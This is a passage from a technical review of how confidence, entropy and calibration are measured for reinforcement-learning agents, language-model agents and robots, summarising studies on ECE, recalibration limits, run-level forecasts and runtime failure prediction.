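| A mistyped reward makes the agent turn back at the last lane every time | South | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars are close on all four sides, and the agent always goes north | North | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 0.98 assumes that the agent nearly always gets across from there. A score of 1 for the agent that turns back is accurate for a user who wants to predict its next move, but a user deciding whether to let it cross alone needs the 0 in the last column.

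*Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) contains an extreme case of this confusion. It describes a controller that chooses from a large set of configurations for a language-model agent, whose actions a language model generates as text. The paper uses the softmax score of the chosen configuration as the controller's confidence and compares it with the success rate. Over 240 runs, the mean confidence was 0.0014, while the success rate was 64 percent with one learning method and 58 percent with another. Such a low score is unremarkable when hundreds of options share the probability, but as a forecast of success it is too low by a factor of more than 400. A system that called a person whenever confidence was below one half would have called one for every run.

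Entropy is not a reliable sign of whether an action is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can be confidently wrong when entropy is low, and that a step with high entropy can be safe because the agent is choosing among equally valid actions. *Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' confident errors to stable misconceptions, and says that their uncertain errors usually come from exploratory attempts.

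In *ExpSeek* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, correct steps had lower entropy on average than incorrect ones. The paper calls entropy a "noisy but valid signal" for the steps before the final answer. Entropy can help a supervisor choose which steps to inspect first, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular step is right.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

A score is *calibrated* if its values match the frequency of the event it refers to. If C is the score and Y is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, this means

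P(Y = 1 | C = p) = p

for every value p that the score can take. For instance, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines a robot's confidence as the probability that its task will succeed. A calibrated robot should then complete 80 percent of the trials for which it reports a confidence of 0.8.

The usual measure of how far a score falls short is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting the predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

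ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

Suppose an agent makes 300 decisions. It reports a confidence of 0.9 for 200 of them and gets 150 right, and it reports 0.6 for the other 100 and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin, where accuracy is 0.75, and zero in the second. The ECE is 200/300 × 0.15 + 100/300 × 0, which is 0.10. For uses where one unreliable range of scores could be dangerous, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

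A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. Of the 300 decisions, 210 are right, so an agent that reported 0.7 every time would have an ECE of 0, but its scores wouldn't help anyone tell right decisions from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report other measures. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and it reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right decisions from wrong ones.

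| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as reported | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.220 |
| 0.7 every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.205 |

The constant score has a better Brier score than the reported one, although it carries no information about individual decisions. The score in the last row is the best of the three because it has the right level and still distinguishes between the two groups.

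ECE can also fall without any improvement in the confidence score. If an agent always reports 0.95 and its accuracy rises from 70 to 90 percent during training, the ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.05. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns of this effect and adds a version of ECE that isolates overconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Lin and colleagues note that changing the number or boundaries of the bins can change which method appears best.

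Neural networks are often overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a 5-layer image classifier closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence.

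### Deciding which actions were right

The designer of an image classifier can compare the classifier's answers with known labels, but in reinforcement learning the best action is usually unknown. A researcher with a simulator could try every alternative action many times from the same point, much as Grushin and colleagues did with random actions. That takes a lot of computing time, so most studies use a substitute for this test.

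The simplest way to check a confidence score is to compare it with the outcome of the run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains language-model agents to report their confidence at each step and scores every report against whether the run eventually succeeded. A correct early move therefore counts as a failure if the run later fails. This scoring is appropriate for a forecast of the run but is a poor test of confidence in an individual move.

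Another substitute is the accuracy of a prediction about the action. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), a model for agents that use software tools predicts the value of a possible action and gives its confidence in that prediction. The study counts predicted values above 0.5 as forecasts of success and the rest as forecasts of failure, then measures how often the forecasts at each confidence level were right. A confidence of 0.9 can therefore mean that the model is confident the action will fail. Without a training term for confidence, the confidence scores were almost constant (mean 0.498, standard deviation 0.029).

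Researchers can also check estimates of reward, which doesn't require labelling actions. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only recorded data to estimate how much reward a policy will earn. Calibration reduced the mean error of this estimate from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a collection of recorded data sets, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a pole-balancing task. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calibrates a model of the environment and proves that, in a simple setting, the calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy even if the model differs from the true environment. That value is an average over the situations the policy encounters, so it can be correct even when the agent's estimates for actions it never takes are far off. A correct value therefore doesn't establish that the agent picks the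 best action.

In some simulated tasks, a planning program can judge each step. Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores with a built-in expert planner, and counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the planner's remaining route to the goal. They also tried stricter definitions, such as requiring each step to shorten the route.

### Recalibration and its limits

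If a score is consistently too high or too low, a designer can correct it without retraining the agent. The designer collects runs that played no part in training, compares the scores with what happened, and fits a rule that converts old scores into new ones. Guo and colleagues compared several such rules:

- *Histogram binning* replaces every score in a bin with that bin's accuracy. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 stays the same.
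- *Temperature scaling* has one adjustable number. For a yes-or-no score, it divides the logarithm of the odds by a temperature. A temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75, as required, but also turns 0.6 into 0.55.
- *Platt scaling* multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one number and adds another. Two numbers are enough to correct both scores in the example.

Temperature scaling was often the most effective method in one set of tests on images and documents. Rules with few adjustable numbers need less data, which matters in robotics because every labelled run takes time. *VLAConf* (2026) fits Platt scaling to a small set of successful and failed robot runs. Its original score is higher when the robot's situation is less like those in successful runs, and the fitted rule converts that score into a probability of success.

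Recalibration corrects the level of a score but usually leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked another agent built on the same model to inspect each solution and estimate the chance that it worked. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73 percent, but only 35 percent of the solutions worked. Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was only 0.58, so a user could probably learn little more from the corrected score than that about a third of the solutions work.

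The correction also assumes that future cases will resemble the held-out ones, as Guo and colleagues state. Suppose the designer of a road-crossing agent collects the held-out runs on a road with slow cars and uses them to correct a score of 0.9 to 0.75. If the cars then speed up and only 40 percent of the decisions with that score are right, the corrected score is too high by 0.35. An agent that does not observe the cars' speed will keep reporting 0.75.

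*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and Dillon, 2019) reports a large comparison of classifiers in which ordinary recalibration fell short when the data changed. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2020), recalibrated predictions became highly overconfident on a changed type of data. Disturbing the held-out examples before fitting the correction prepared it for less familiar inputs and gave better results.

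An agent's policy determines which situations it gets into, so retraining the agent may make an earlier correction to its confidence score inaccurate, even if the environment stays the same. Lin and colleagues describe this risk for a small agent that learns to copy a larger one. A score calibrated on the larger agent's runs will be too high in situations that the larger agent could handle and the smaller one cannot. They found no study that had measured the size of this error.

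### Why accurate steps do not give an accurate forecast

Even a perfectly calibrated score for each step is not enough to forecast the run. Suppose an agent has to take ten steps, each step is right 95 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the run. The chance of success depends on how the mistakes are distributed:

- If mistakes are independent, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.
- If they coincide, so that 5 percent of runs go wrong at every step and the rest at none, it is 95 percent.
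- If no run ever contains more than one mistake, ten separate groups of 5 percent fail, and it is 50 percent.

A confidence of 0.95 at every step is calibrated in all three cases. Mistakes tend to occur together when they share a cause. For example, if the agent cannot observe that all the cars are unusually fast, every step of the crossing is more dangerous.

Lin and colleagues prove the point with a two-step agent and one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. A confidence of ½ at each step is calibrated either way, and multiplying the two gives ¼ either way. In general, if two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both succeed is

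p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Multiplying the steps' success rates is correct only if ρ is zero.

Multiplication does work if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds *given that all the earlier ones did*. These probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps because few runs reach them without a mistake.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in a language-model agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, which they ran on ALFWorld. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps predicted that 49 percent of runs would have no wrong step in the first 20 steps, but 62 percent had none. At 50 steps, the prediction was 14 percent and the actual figure was 27 percent. The correlation between getting a step right and having made no earlier mistakes was about 0.04 under the most lenient definition of a right step and 0.40 under the strictest.

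Overconfidence about individual steps can matter much more than correlation between steps. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, and a chain counted as successful if all four answers were right. When the questions were mathematics problems answered in one conversation, 42 percent of chains succeeded. Multiplying the true success rates of the steps gives 37 percent, but multiplying the model's stated confidences gives 84 percent. Almost all of that error comes from overconfidence at individual steps.

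### Comparing forecasts with the step number

A forecast of whether a run will succeed can be checked against the outcome without deciding which steps were right. Lin and colleagues propose measuring this with the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*, or TC-ECE. They pair the agent's forecast at each checkpoint along a run with the run's outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), then apply the ECE formula to all the pairs.

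The experiments used four language models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. They could take up to six steps per question but usually took about three. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did household tasks in ALFWorld, where they could take up to 50 steps and averaged 33.5 and 38.3, respectively. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and the probability that it would eventually succeed.

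For comparison, the researchers fitted a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. Lower TC-ECE and higher AUROC are better:

| Model and task | TC-ECE, stated forecast | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

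The stated forecasts did not consistently beat the step number. On ALFWorld they were clearly worse on both measures and on the Brier score. For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences were inconclusive after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's forecasts ranked the runs better than the step number did but were much worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248.

The step number predicts success well on ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing runs continue towards the step limit. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of task and succeeded 97 percent of the time, while on the hardest it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 13.5 percent of the time.

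The baseline also had an advantage in calibration, since the researchers fitted it to the outcomes of other runs but used the agents' forecasts as stated. When they recalibrated the forecasts in the same way, calibration became about as good as the baseline's, but ranking remained worse on ALFWorld. For Llama, recalibration turned nearly every forecast into the average success rate over all checkpoints. This brought TC-ECE below 0.001, so the forecasts would have ranked best on calibration error alone, even though they were useless.

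Llama's original AUROC of 0.293 means its forecasts of success tended to be higher for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. A likely reason is that its stated probability of success rose during a run, while most late checkpoints came from runs that were about to fail.

The AUROC also favours the step number because it compares checkpoints from all steps together, so a score gains by separating late steps from early ones. The step number can't help a supervisor compare two runs that are both at step 20, but an agent's forecast might.

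Hathidara tests separately for the effects of the step number, the difficulty of the task and the quality of the particular attempt. Training an ALFWorld agent to forecast its own success reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. The trained agent could identify from its first step which tasks it would fail. It had more difficulty telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, so much of the improvement came from recognizing difficult tasks.

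*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) derives a forecast from the model's probabilities for the text it generates throughout a run, instead of relying on what the agent states. Lin and colleagues did not test that method, so their results do not show whether the step number would forecast better.

### Overconfidence late in the run

TC-ECE combines all checkpoints, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose an agent's estimated chance of success is 60 percent at 100 early checkpoints and 100 late ones. If 80 of the early checkpoints and 40 of the late ones belong to successful runs, 120 of the 200 estimates, or 60 percent, are followed by success, so the TC-ECE is zero. But the early estimates are 20 points too low and the late ones 20 points too high.

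Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts by step. The gap is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence (all figures are rounded):

| Step | Stated probability | Success rate | Gap | Gap after recalibration | Runs reaching the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 | 300 |
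| 2 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 | 299 |
| 3 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 | 256 |
| 4 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 | 55 |
| 5 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 | 29 |
| 6 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 | 15 |

Across all 954 checkpoints, the average stated probability is 64 percent and the success rate is 63 percent, so the overall level looks right. Recalibrating all the steps together reduced the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late forecasts as overconfident as before, because most checkpoints come from the first three steps and largely determine the correction. Correcting each step separately would require many more long runs, since only 15 reached step six.

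The other three models were also most overconfident late in their runs. Qwen3.5-9B's gap went from −12 points over the first ten steps to +42 over the last ten, and Llama's from +30 to +83. Gemini's went from +25 to +61, although the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. The long runs used only small open-weight models, so the results may not apply to long runs with stronger models.

At the same late steps, the two ALFWorld agents were underconfident about their individual actions. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its current action was 31 points too low on average, while its forecast for the run was 42 points too high. Because these errors are in opposite directions, a user who adjusted one score by the other's error would make that score less accurate.

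Kaddour and colleagues found that their coding agents' forecasts fell during a run. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58 percent a quarter of the way through a run to 17 percent three-quarters of the way through, below its actual success rate of 27 percent. Part of the difference between the studies may come from how they chose checkpoints. Kaddour and colleagues measured every run at the same fractions of its length, whereas the late steps in the other study include only long runs, which mostly fail. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts also fell after step three, but its success rate fell faster. The drop in the coding agents' estimates was not much help either, because it was similar in successful and failed runs.

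A warning late in a run may also leave too little time to recover. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama. At that step, average confidence in the action was 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama, so a monitor that flags low confidence would have had little to flag. In about 60 percent of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, as measured by the planner's remaining route. Only 10 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's runs with an error and 8 percent of Llama's succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent undoing the error's effects.

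## Language-model agents and robots that generate their actions

The road-crossing agent has four moves, so a user can count how often it makes each one. A language-model agent writes its action as text, such as a search query or a line of code, and many robots generate a stretch of movement at once. These agents have no short list of actions to count, and two outputs that look different can be the same action.

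Suppose a language model controls the road-crossing agent. After one observation it writes "go north" with probability 0.4, "move north" with 0.3, "walk north" with 0.2 and "go east" with 0.1. The first three strings mean the same move, so the agent goes north 90 percent of the time, although the most likely string has a probability of 0.4. The entropy is 1.28 over the four strings but 0.33 over the two moves. Evenness can't be calculated for the strings, because its formula needs a fixed number of possible strings and there isn't one.

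Similar strings can also be very different actions. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, point out that a wrong indent can make Python code invalid. Anyone measuring the spread therefore has to decide first which strings count as the same action. This is easy when a program converts the text into one of four moves. For search queries and code, Kang and colleagues used another language model as a judge. If the judge draws finer distinctions, the measured entropy of the same strings will be higher.

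### Three sources of a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole action, but this penalizes long actions. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token command has a probability of 0.77 and a twenty-token command has a probability of 0.36. Averaging the probabilities removes this penalty but can hide a low-probability token. For example, nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.5 average 0.97, even if the token at 0.5 determines which file the command deletes.

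Repeated sampling runs the model many times from the same point, groups the outputs that amount to the same action and counts the groups. It works for commercial models whose providers do not release token probabilities, but it multiplies the computation needed for each decision.

Having the model state its confidence along with the action takes less computation. But the stated number is generated text, so it need not match either the token probabilities or how often the model would repeat the action. Hathidara's agents, for example, write a number from 0 to 100 with each action, and the system records 0.5 if the number is missing or malformed, which makes a formatting mistake look like uncertainty.

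Token probability and repeated sampling can give opposite results when a model reasons in writing before it acts. Suppose the reasoning ends in favour of north in half of the runs and in favour of east in the other half. Once the reasoning has settled on a move, the model gives that move's token a probability close to 1. The token probability then suggests near-perfect certainty in every run, while the moves themselves split evenly. The entropy of the action divides into two parts, just as it did for an ensemble, with the reasoning in the role of the ensemble member:

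H(action) = average H(action, given the reasoning) + I(action; reasoning)

The last term is the mutual information between the action and the reasoning. Token probabilities computed after the reasoning reflect only the first term. To measure the total, a researcher must generate new reasoning for each sample.

### Counting moves in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They found that the probability of the action token approached 1 once the model had finished reasoning. This made the probability useless as a measure of uncertainty, so they counted actions instead.

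The agent had to reach a goal on a square grid with walls by moving up, down, left or right. At each step it received the whole grid as text. The researchers used grids with sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 squares and six obstacle densities, from fully open to a maze without loops. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each grid, for 3,000 runs in total. A run ended when the agent reached the goal or had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route required.

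For every square the agent visited, they calculated how often it made each move there and took the entropy of those frequencies. This is essentially the counting method that Sequeira and Gervasio applied to Frogger in 2020, but here the language model did not change between runs, so the counts describe a single policy and include none from training. They do depend on the sampling temperature, which was 0.7.

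As the grids got larger and denser, the share of optimal moves fell and the average entropy rose. Ties between equally good moves do not explain the increase, because they become rarer as density rises and should therefore lower the entropy. An open grid often has two equally short ways to the goal, while a maze without loops has only one right move at each position. Mirroring or rotating the grids made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the entropy depends more on difficulty than on the particular layout.

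Because these are averages over whole grids, they show that the agent varies its moves more on harder grids, but not that its mistakes occur on the squares where it varies most. The entropy estimate is also probably too low for squares that only one or two of the ten runs reached, because small samples bias it downward.

Two other measures in the study handle ties between equally good moves less well. The first, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the distribution of the agent's moves differs from that of an optimal policy that splits evenly between equally good moves. An agent that always picks the same one of two optimal moves never makes a mistake but still has a positive divergence. The second is a calibration error that uses the frequency of each move as the agent's confidence in it, so an agent that alternates between two optimal moves appears underconfident. Arghal and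 colleagues report that the calibration error gave them no additional insight.

A preference can also come from something irrelevant to the task. In a version with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent on the same grids without a key.

Counting actions works here because the agent visits the same squares many times and has only four moves. A web-browsing agent rarely sees the same page with the same history twice, so to count its actions, a researcher would have to restore the exact situation and sample from it many times.

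### Token probability at tool calls

In a similar experiment, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model that answers questions about images, to use a Python interpreter, a web search and a tool for zooming in. They took the reasoning that had led to a tool call in a failed run, kept it fixed and had the model write the call 16 times. The judge sorted the 16 calls into 2.9 to 3.4 groups on average, depending on the tool, but for about 30 percent of the pieces of reasoning, all 16 fell into one group. So the reasoning often did not determine the action, whereas in the grid world it nearly always did. This is probably because reasoning can easily name one of the grid world's four moves in full, but seldom contains the exact query or code for a tool call.

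Token probabilities are therefore more informative at tool calls. During training, Kang and colleagues chose which failed calls to retry by their average token probability, starting with the lowest. They would have preferred to use exact entropy, but that requires the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary at each token, which their system could not provide without extra computation. To check the substitute, they measured the Pearson correlation between average entropy and negative average token confidence, which was 0.843.

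Entropy and the confidence score agree partly because both summarize the same probabilities. Entropy is the average of −ln p over the tokens the model might write, and the confidence score is the average of p over the tokens it did write. Each point in the comparison is also an average over one training step. If the model becomes more certain during training, average entropy will fall and average confidence will rise, even if the two measures rank individual calls within a step differently. The correlation therefore does not test the ranking within a step, which the method depends on.

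The comparison also doesn't show that either measure predicts success, because it includes only calls from failed runs. Testing that would require comparing their scores with scores from successful runs.

An experiment on the training method is more informative. When Kang and colleagues chose the calls to retry at random instead of by confidence, the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 53.9 to 51.0 percent. Low confidence therefore seems to identify calls worth retrying. But a call can be worth retrying because the model has several alternatives, even if its first attempt was unlikely to be wrong.

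### What training does to the spread

The level of these scores depends on how the model was trained. Many reasoning models learn from *verifiable rewards*, which means that a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is correct. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, describe how policy entropy falls during such training while performance rises. They cite a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to this pattern:

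R = −a e^H + b

Here R is performance, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are constants. According to the formula, performance reaches its maximum, b − a, when the entropy is zero.

The entropy falls because training mostly reinforces answers that were already likely. For a simplified policy, the change in entropy at each update is approximately the negative of the covariance between an action's log-probability and the change in its score. When an update raises the scores of likely answers most, this covariance is positive and the entropy falls, but the entropy can rise when an update raises the score of a rare but correct answer.

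Lower entropy therefore doesn't mean the model can solve more problems. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that training with verifiable rewards improves pass@1, the chance that one attempt is right, but not pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right. Suppose a model answers one question correctly half the time and never solves a second one. After training, it always answers the first correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the second. Pass@1 rises from 25 to 50 percent, while pass@16 stays at about 50 percent. Because the model is now completely consistent on both questions, the user can't tell from its entropy which answer to trust.

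Zhang and colleagues used certainty itself as the reward for training language models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding concentrated token probabilities without checking any answers. Accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose at first, generally for about 20 training steps, and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better. Meanwhile, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the rechecking of an earlier step. Another model, already specialized in mathematics, kept improving throughout training.

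This experiment changes certainty directly, so it is better evidence than a correlation that certainty and skill can separate.

### Asking agents how confident they are

In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked agents in the video game Minecraft to state their confidence. The agents used GPT-4V or one of two models fine-tuned for the game, MineLLM and STEVE. Their 30 tasks ranged from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. The agents rated separately how well they perceived the scene and how well they could plan and carry out the actions. The researchers ran each task five times and averaged the ratings over the steps of those runs.

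They compared a direct question with several other prompts. Asking the agent to reason step by step before rating itself was among the best. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better:

| Model | ECE, direct question | ECE, step by step | AUROC, direct question | AUROC, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| STEVE | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| MineLLM | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

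Yu and colleagues also had the agents sample several actions, reinterpret the scene and consider what-if scenarios before answering the direct question. With all three techniques, GPT-4V had an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, about the same as with step-by-step reasoning alone.

Small differences in these results may be noise. In a test of how often to repeat each technique, the three series had ECEs of 0.18, 0.25 and 0.23 before any technique was in use. The improvements in the table are larger than the spread between these values. But these agents may, like Hathidara's, be better at recognizing hard tasks than at judging their current attempt.

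Ratings of perception separated success from failure somewhat better than ratings of reasoning (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.71). A supervisor could use the separate ratings to decide whether an agent needs a better view of the scene or advice about its plan, which a single number would not show.

Other methods check the evidence in a run rather than rely on the agent's overall impression. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) breaks the claim that the task is complete into smaller claims, estimates confidence in each from the record of the run, and combines the results. In tests with three language models and three benchmarks, it reports substantially better calibration than stated confidence or scores based on token probabilities. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* estimates confidence from features such as the entropy of the first steps and changes in confidence during the run. After training on several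 data sets, it had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared on GAIA, a benchmark outside its training data. Both methods need a record of the agent's work, so they are better suited to reviewing a run than to judging its first action.

### Entropy of a robot's movement plans

Many recent robots learn by imitating demonstrations and generate a short sequence of future movements, called an *action chunk*. They often use diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into a chunk step by step. These methods can generate any number of chunks but don't give their probabilities, so researchers have to estimate the entropy from samples.

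Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compute an *action-chunk entropy*. At each decision the robot generates a batch of plans. For each future time step, the method sorts the planned positions of the robot's hand into bins along each axis and calculates the entropy of the counts. It then adds up the results over all the steps in the chunk:

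S = Σᵢ Ê(positions planned for step i)

Here Ê is the entropy estimated from the bins.

They use entropy instead of variance because a robot may have several good but very different options. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and half of its plans put the hand 10 centimetres to the left while the other half put it 10 centimetres to the right. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, but the plans fill only two bins, so the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If a second robot has eight plans spaced one centimetre apart, each in its own bin, the standard deviation is only 2.3 centimetres but the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08. Judged by variance, the first robot would seem less certain, even though it has narrowed its plans to two clear options and the second robot has not settled on any.

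The score treats each time step separately, which makes it quicker to compute but loses information. If half the plans stay left throughout and half stay right, the entropy is the same as if every plan jumped between left and right at random. The score also depends on bin width, since a wide bin can hide small but important differences.

Römer and colleagues tested whether the score predicts failure in five tasks. In the three simulated tasks, the robot sorted blocks, stacked blocks or pushed a T-shaped object into place. In the two real-world tasks, it folded a rope into a pretzel or pushed a chair. To cause failures, they changed the objects or their starting positions. They set the alarm thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real-world task.

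They also measured how unfamiliar the robot's observations were by training one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on familiar observations. The copy is poor when an observation is new. Their combined method, FIPER, raises an alarm only if both scores are high over a recent stretch of time. The table gives the balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 0.5.

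| Task | Action-chunk entropy | Unfamiliar observations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shape | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Folding a pretzel | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The best of four earlier methods averaged 0.69, so entropy alone was a useful warning sign. Most of the benefit of combining it with the other score came from one task, pushing the chair. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the time window length and threshold type that worked best on these same tasks.

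The combined method detected 91 percent of failures, on average after 30 percent of the maximum run length, but it also raised an alarm in 35 percent of successful runs. If 10 of every 100 runs fail, a supervisor would get about 41 alarms, 32 of them false. Another type of threshold reduced false alarms to 16 percent of successful runs but detected only 72 percent of failures. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms in familiar conditions, but only for the second type of threshold.

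They also found that adding up a score over the whole run can make a method look better than it is. Failed runs tend to last longer, so their total is higher even if the score at each step looks normal. The alarm then comes late and mostly reflects the length of the run, much like the step-number baseline of Lin and colleagues. Adding up only the scores from the most recent steps avoids this.

### Robots that write movements as tokens

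Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Some, such as OpenVLA, choose a token for each of seven components of a movement, including wrist rotation and gripper opening. This makes their token probabilities easy to read.

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel used the average probability of the chosen tokens to estimate the chance of success. They tested this on four models in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, running 500 trials per model on each group of tasks.

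Before the first movement, OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have lower calibration error on tasks where they succeeded more often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear trend. Zollo and Zemel suggest this may be because these two models encode movements more indirectly, so their token probabilities are less closely tied to the movement.

Calibration changed during a run. For OpenVLA it improved sharply until about the halfway point, where the gap in confidence between successful and failed runs also tended to be largest. After that it levelled off or got worse again. A robot that has already knocked over the bottle may still be sure of its next movement, even though it can no longer complete the task. (The researchers could find the halfway point only afterwards, since nobody knows during a run how long it will last.)

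Averaging the confidence over all steps so far lowered the Brier score but generally raised the calibration error. Failed runs had lower averages, as they should, but the averages were still far too high. Near the end of the run, even the group with the lowest averages had high confidence, but almost none of its runs succeeded.

Averaging can also hide a brief rise in uncertainty before a failure. Suppose a robot's entropy is 0.2 for 195 steps and jumps to 2.0 for five steps just before it drops something. Its average is 0.245, lower than that of a robot whose entropy is a harmless 0.3 throughout. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) therefore uses the highest value over short windows. Successful runs can have brief peaks too, so the paper's method gives more weight to peaks that coincide with rapid back-and-forth movement. The paper reports substantially better failure prediction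 on LIBERO.

The wording of the instruction also affects the robot's confidence. Zollo and Zemel had a language model rephrase each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the robot's confidence over them, while the robot still followed the original instruction. This lowered the calibration error in five of six settings, by up to roughly 40 percent for OpenVLA, and raised it slightly for MolmoAct. They also found that averaging confidence over the seven components of an action can mislead, because confidence is systematically too high for some components and too low for others. They propose recalibrating each component separately before averaging.

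Finally, Zollo and Zemel sketched a rule for stopping a robot that is putting a wine bottle on a rack. The robot stops if its confidence is among the lowest 10 percent for that point in the task and its hand is close to an object. In one run, confidence fell sharply between 20 and 40 percent of the way through, and the robot later knocked the bottle down. The rule could have stopped it before it touched the bottle. In another run, confidence was low at the start but recovered, and the robot succeeded. The rule would have let it continue because its hand was not yet near anything. In a third run, confidence dropped while the robot was gripping an object, so the rule would have stopped it even though it went on to succeed. Zollo and Zemel present these runs as illustrations and did not measure how many failures the rule would prevent.

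## Ways of passing the estimate to a person

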